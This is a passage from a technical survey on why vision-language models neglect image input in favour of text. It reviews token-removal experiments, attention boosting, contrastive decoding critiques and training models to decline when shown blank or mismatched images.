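- **Sink tokens** are nearly identical in every photograph. They have unusually large values in the image encoder or attract a lot of attention in the backbone.
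- **Dead tokens** are also nearly identical across photographs, but they receive little attention and don't resemble any meaningful word. They make up about 30% of the total.
- **Alive tokens**, about 60% of the total, vary with the photograph and lie closer to the word vectors.

Removing the sinks had made no difference to the average score. Fan and colleagues also removed all the dead tokens, and then the same number of other tokens at random:

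| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | False claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Dead | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| Others, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Removing the dead tokens did no harm and even helped the model locate objects. About 60% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens therefore seem to carry the useful information.

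Those tokens need little further processing for most tasks. Fan and colleagues trained versions of the model in which the image skipped the first few layers of the backbone. When the image entered at layer 4, 5 or 6, average scores were 52.9 to 53.3, slightly above the original 52.7, though retraining may have helped the models adapt.

Finding a word close to a token doesn't show what the model will answer. In one example, the model correctly answered that a "9" was green, although the researchers found nothing related to green in the digit's token at any layer. Its answer was still green after they recoloured the digit blue, but when they changed the background colour, the answer changed to match.

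The division into three groups may apply only to older models. Fan and colleagues found no such clusters of repeated tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, and suggest that newer encoders produce less repetitive tokens.

Dead tokens may have some use even in LLaVA-1.5. In *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that discard half the image tokens, and stopped each from discarding tokens in a chosen group. Protecting alive tokens raised scores by 1.1% to 1.3% on average. Protecting dead tokens changed scores by +0.1% and −0.1% with two methods and +0.9% with the third, DivPrune.

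If the number of tokens stays fixed, keeping more dead tokens means discarding more alive ones, so we would have expected a clear loss. One possible explanation for why there wasn't one is that the alive tokens repeat much of the same information. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that removing many dead tokens at once may change how the remaining tokens attend to each other.

### Analysing image tokens without words

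Comparing image tokens with word vectors can miss properties that no single word describes, such as a patch's position. In *Beyond the Vocabulary*, Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) instead used independent component analysis, which separates a mixture into parts that vary independently, like the voices in a recording of a crowded room. They ran three models on 740 photographs without any text. At each layer, they extracted 740 directions from the image tokens' hidden states and looked at the 100 tokens that scored highest on each.

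In Qwen3-VL-8B, the highest-scoring tokens for one direction showed broccoli and those for another showed zebras. Other directions corresponded to the upper left of the image or to black regions. Directions for object types were common in the early layers of all three models and less common in the middle ones. They became more common again in the later layers of LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma-3 but stayed rare in Qwen3-VL, where directions for position became more common instead.

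Some of the object directions may correspond to individual photographs rather than types of object. There were as many directions as photographs and only ten photographs per type of object, so a direction that picks out a single zebra photograph could count as a direction for zebras. Extracting only 74 directions from Qwen3-VL changed the proportions but not the trend across layers.

This method finds its directions before anyone supplies labels, so unlike a trained probe, it can't learn the labels by accident. The results suggest that a weighted sum can extract both an object's position and its type from what reaches the backbone. Kitano and colleagues stress that they didn't test whether the models use these directions to answer. Their results also mean that a token that resembles no word may still carry information. Fan and colleagues' removal experiment is therefore better evidence than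 the lack of a matching word that LLaVA-1.5's dead tokens carry little.

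## Whether raising attention to the signal makes models use it

If models neglect the signal because they attend to it too little, raising that attention should make their answers depend on it more. Several remedies for text dominance raise attention to the signal, so researchers can use them to test this explanation. A change in attention proves little unless the answers also improve.

### Dropping image tokens

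Wu and colleagues tried to reduce text dominance by shortening the image. On MMMU-Pro, they dropped some of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, either at random or with FasterVLM, a method that keeps the patches receiving the most attention from a summary token in the image encoder. The MDIs are for the last two layers:

| Tokens dropped | MDI, random | Accuracy, random | MDI, FasterVLM | Accuracy, FasterVLM |
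|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.63 | 33.23% | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| 50% | 8.98 | 31.30% | 8.84 | 33.30% |
| 75% | 5.74 | 31.79% | 5.77 | 33.58% |
| 90% | 3.49 | 30.29% | 3.46 | 33.70% |

With 90% of the tokens removed, the two versions had almost the same MDI, but their accuracy differed by 3.4 points. Versions with nearly the same attention balance can therefore use the image differently, because MDI doesn't measure which patches the model has kept. The 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 showed the same pattern.

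The lower MDI did not noticeably improve the answers either. FasterVLM cut it by more than three quarters, yet accuracy rose by only 0.47 points, or about eight questions if the test used all 1,730. Losing patches may have cancelled out some benefit, but the result does not suggest that the imbalance was limiting accuracy.

Dropping tokens also doesn't raise attention to the image as a whole. An MDI of 3.46 with about 58 image tokens left implies that the image received roughly 12% of the attention, down from 28%. The MDI fell because far fewer tokens shared this smaller amount.

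The result is similar for video. Wu and colleagues halved the video tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested the model on 2,000 questions. Keeping the half that received the most attention lowered the MDI from 524 to 272 and raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. Keeping a random half lowered the MDI to 314, but accuracy fell to 58%.

### Adding to the attention scores

Attention boosting changes the scores while the model runs, without any training. The simplest version adds the same number b to the score of every signal token before the softmax:

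new score = score + b

Suppose a text token has a score of 2 and two image tokens have scores of 1 and 0. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the image gets a third of the attention. Adding 1 to both image scores changes the weights to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 and raises the image's share to 58%. The first image token still gets 2.7 times as much attention as the second. A uniform boost can therefore increase the image's influence, but it can't move attention from the background to the relevant object.

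Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, used a version that depends on each score:

new score = score + α × |score|

"Paying More Attention to Image" found that models that named an absent object while describing a photograph often named it again when given only the preceding text. To counter this, the method raises each image token's attention score by α times the score's absolute value, with α = 0.5 for LLaVA. It was intended to boost weakly attended tokens less, but it does this only for positive scores. A score of −4 rises by 2, while a score of 1 rises by only 0.5. The paper reports fewer invented objects in several models, but the full method also subtracts predictions made without the image, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of boosting attention.

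Boosting the image throughout an answer can do serious harm. Gupta and colleagues tested this on photographs paired with captions that described a different spatial relation, such as a zebra facing the other way. The model had to state both relations in a fixed format. They boosted attention to the image at every word, or boosted the image only at the first token of its relation and the caption only at the first token of its own:

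| Model | Boost | Image relation correct | Caption relation correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | none | 24.3% | 54.1% | 21.3% |
| | image, every word | 15.1% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| | matching source, one token each | 52.9% | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | none | 31.3% | 63.9% | 28.5% |
| | image, every word | 31.8% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| | matching source, one token each | 39.6% | 84.5% | 37.1% |
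| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 55.7% | 81.4% | 50.7% |
| | image, every word | 29.0% | 30.7% | 16.1% |
| | matching source, one token each | 59.3% | 87.6% | 53.4% |

The constant boost takes attention away from the instructions and the answer's earlier words, which the model also needs. In a separate test, models got stuck repeating phrases such as "the fruit" when their attention to earlier words was blocked.

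The selective boost is good evidence that attention at a decisive step affects the answer. But the researchers knew from the answer format which source the model should use at each step, and they gave it that information through the boost. The gains may therefore come largely from keeping the two sources apart, especially as the captions benefited too. An ordinary question doesn't indicate when the model should use the image.

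Boosting attention at a well-chosen moment has helped in other tests. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) examined models that write that they are checking the image again but fail to do so properly. It reports that doubling attention to the image at that point raised accuracy by 18.2% in a model trained to reason at length. Too little attention was therefore at least part of the problem, though the boost only partly restored performance.

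The location of attention within the image also matters. *Tinted Frames* (2026) found that models attend less to the image when a question is put in yes/no or multiple-choice form than when it is open-ended. On a test of fine visual detail, restoring total attention to the image raised accuracy by 2.7 points for yes/no questions and 1.6 for multiple choice. Directing attention to the relevant region raised accuracy by 2.0 and 2.9 points, respectively. Across the tasks, correcting the location helped more widely than increasing the total.

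A very strong intervention on attention can work when it is limited to certain heads. *Gaze Heads* (2026) used strips of six pictures and forced 100 selected heads to attend to one picture and not the other five. The model's answer then matched the chosen picture 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Applying the same change to other heads chosen at random did not redirect the answer, and applying it to all heads destroyed the output. The experiment shows that attention can determine which part of an image an answer describes, but it did not test whether the model uses images more than text.

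Choosing heads by how much they attend to the image is less promising. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), the selected sets of heads had three to six times the image attention of random sets from the same layers, but steered answers no better. Among the random sets, several measures of image attention together explained only 3% of the variation in steering. The choice of layers matters too. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) boosts image tokens in deep layers and warns that boosting them in shallow layers could disrupt basic language processing.

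### Interventions on the first token

Attention sinks take much of the attention, so researchers have also tried to free some of it. Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the first token in their task combining a fruit photograph with an arithmetic puzzle. Accuracy on the fruit rose from 64.9% to 71.1% in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and from 64.8% to 67.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Accuracy on the arithmetic also rose, from about 4% to 12–14%, so the benefit was not specific to the image.

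Zhu and colleagues instead put useful information into the first token. At one layer, while the model processes the prompt, their method lifts the causal mask for this token alone, so that it can attend to the whole prompt. Later tokens that attend to it then receive a summary of the image and question. The method needs no training, but they chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the questions.

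In all four image models, accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks was 0.7 to 2.6 points higher with the summary than with the best alternative. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On POPE, Gemma-3-4B scored 82.8% with the summary and 83.9% when it answered directly. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

The measurements don't support a simple link between attention to the image and accuracy. In the Gemma models, most of the attention freed from the first token went to the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, almost all of it went to the question and instructions, yet only this model improved on all four benchmarks. The question's tokens may have carried image information, as they did in Kaduri and colleagues' knockout tests. However, the method also helped models on text-only tasks. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.6 points on average over the best alternative, although attention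 to its first token fell by only two points.

### Subtracting the answer without the signal

Contrastive decoding leaves attention alone and changes the scores for the next word. The model runs once with the intact signal v and once with a degraded version v*, such as a photograph covered in noise. The second run should show what the model would write from the text alone, and the method subtracts it:

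new score(y) = (1 + α) × score(y | v) − α × score(y | v*)

Suppose the photograph shows a plate but no fork. With the intact image, "plate" scores 3.0 and "fork" scores 3.2. With the noisy image, they score 1.0 and 3.0. If α = 1, the new scores are 5.0 and 3.4, so the model writes "plate". The method works only if degrading the image lowers the scores of real objects more than those of invented ones.

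Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found another explanation for the method's success on POPE, where half the correct answers are "yes". They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on two of its subsets with two methods. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that received little attention:

| Subset | Measure | No contrast | VCD | SID |
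|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| COCO | "yes" answers | 39.2% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| GQA | accuracy | 80.9% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| GQA | "yes" answers | 54.0% | 63.3% | 57.8% |

Both methods produced more "yes" answers because they subtract the model's output for a degraded image, which is mostly "no". This helped on COCO, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, but hurt on GQA, where it had said "yes" too often. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt brought comparable gains.

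In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly said an object was present, VCD pushed that answer further towards "yes" 96.5% of the time. The average push was almost as strong for absent objects as for present ones. Favouring "yes" by the same fixed amount on every question worked better than any of three contrastive methods, although the researchers chose that amount using the questions they tested it on.

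The gains on image descriptions also have another source. These methods exclude any word whose probability is below a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the top word's. In an example from Yin and colleagues, "no" has a probability of 91.2% and "yes" has 8.8%, so the rule excludes "yes" and the model always answers "no". Sampling then becomes much like greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word. Bendre and colleagues tested the rule by itself. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention an absent object:

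| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the exclusion rule | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding without any contrast did best in all three models. Replacing VCD's adjustment in LLaVA-1.5-7B with random numbers of similar size even lowered the model's rate from 57.2% to 51.4%. With 500 images per test, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, but these results are no evidence that the contrast made the models use the image more.

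*Mixture of Decoding* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs the model a second time, keeping only the 20% of image tokens that received the most attention and zeroing the rest. It subtracts the second run's scores only if the two runs' predictions disagree, which it treats as a sign that the attention was wrong. If the predictions agree, it adds the second run's scores, multiplied by four. With this method, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned absent objects in 42.6% of descriptions, compared with 52.8% with sampling and 56.2% with a method that subtracts predictions made without the image. Mixture of Decoding lowered Qwen-VL's score on questions about position, possibly because zeroing tokens removed information about location.

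These gains may also come partly from making sampling more like greedy decoding. When the two runs agree exactly, adding four times the second run's scores to the first multiplies every score by five. If two words had probabilities of 80% and 20%, they would then have 99.9% and 0.1%. This can't explain all of the gains, because subtracting in every case also beat ordinary sampling on another benchmark. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much the attention check contributes.

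### Training on blank and wrong images

Training can change how a model responds to its signal without setting a target for attention. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) addressed the mirage effect by training models not to answer when the image doesn't fit the question. They first trained the projector to match questions with the right images, then trained small additions to the backbone on 3,000 questions. Each question was paired separately with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different domain. The model had to answer when shown the right image and decline when shown any of the other three.

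The test used 1,000 new questions and ten models, some with several training runs. When shown a black or wrong image, the models gave ungrounded answers 45.0% to 88.2% of the time before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Answers that described what the wrong image showed did not count as ungrounded. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overestimated the rates both before and after training.

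The averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where errors remained:

| Image shown | Response measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | ungrounded answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different domain | ungrounded answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | ungrounded answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, but it has to compare details of the image with the question to reject the wrong X-ray. Errors on similar images were the most common kind in every model.

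The main drawback is needless refusals. They ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs and were most common in the runs with the fewest ungrounded answers. In one run of InternVL3-8B, ungrounded answers fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the projector stage:

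| Training examples | Ungrounded, black | Ungrounded, same domain | Ungrounded, different domain | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

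Training on black images taught the model to reject only black images, and general training in refusal helped far less than training with wrong images. Since the question stays the same while the image changes, the trained model's decision to answer or decline must depend on the image. Blurring valid images also made it decline more often.

The training mainly taught the model when to answer, rather than how to read images better. On HallusionBench, which pairs questions to test whether answers depend on the image, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within the margin of error.

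*Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) trains attention directly, by adding a penalty when it misses the image tokens relevant to the answer. In the original models, and even after ordinary fine-tuning, these tokens received less attention on average than the other image tokens. The penalty improved results on visual tasks such as finding a described object, but the gain may not come from attention alone. The penalty also gives the model extra information during training about which image tokens are relevant, and it changed those tokens' hidden states.

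### Explanations of text dominance

Redundant signal tokens explain part of the MDI. Repeating signal tokens raised it, and dropping them lowered it, even when the dropped tokens were chosen at random. But neither result shows that redundancy makes a model ignore its signal, since accuracy depended on which tokens remained. Redundancy also doesn't fully explain text dominance in ChatTS, which has few time-series tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that the scaling information in ChatTS's prompts makes the text more important to the task.

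Training data that models can answer from text is a more direct explanation of neglect. Ahmed and colleagues show that ignoring the image V costs a model, at best, an extra average training loss of

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer A, Q is the question, and I is the information that the image adds to the question. If 90% of ECGs are regular and every question is the same, ignoring the traces costs at least 0.47 bits per answer. If half are regular, it costs at least one bit. The more predictable the answers are from text, the less a model gains by learning to use its signal.

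The experiments support a narrower claim: models answer questions about missing images partly because their training included no such cases. Training a model with the contrast between images that the theory recommends left ungrounded answers near their original level, while adding examples of blank and wrong images reduced them sharply. Training on right images alone raised the overall rate of ungrounded answers from 44.7% to 96.4%. Much of that rise may come from learning to give short answers without comment, rather than from learning to neglect the image, because simply instructing the original model to answer directly raised its rate to 89.9%.

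Text-heavy pretraining is the hardest explanation to test with these interventions, because they all start from a backbone that has already had it. It may well make text easier to use, but training on a few thousand examples, or a boost at the right word, changed the models' answers considerably without repeating the pretraining. Researchers could isolate its effect better by training backbones on different mixtures of text and images from the start, then giving them the same encoder and later training.
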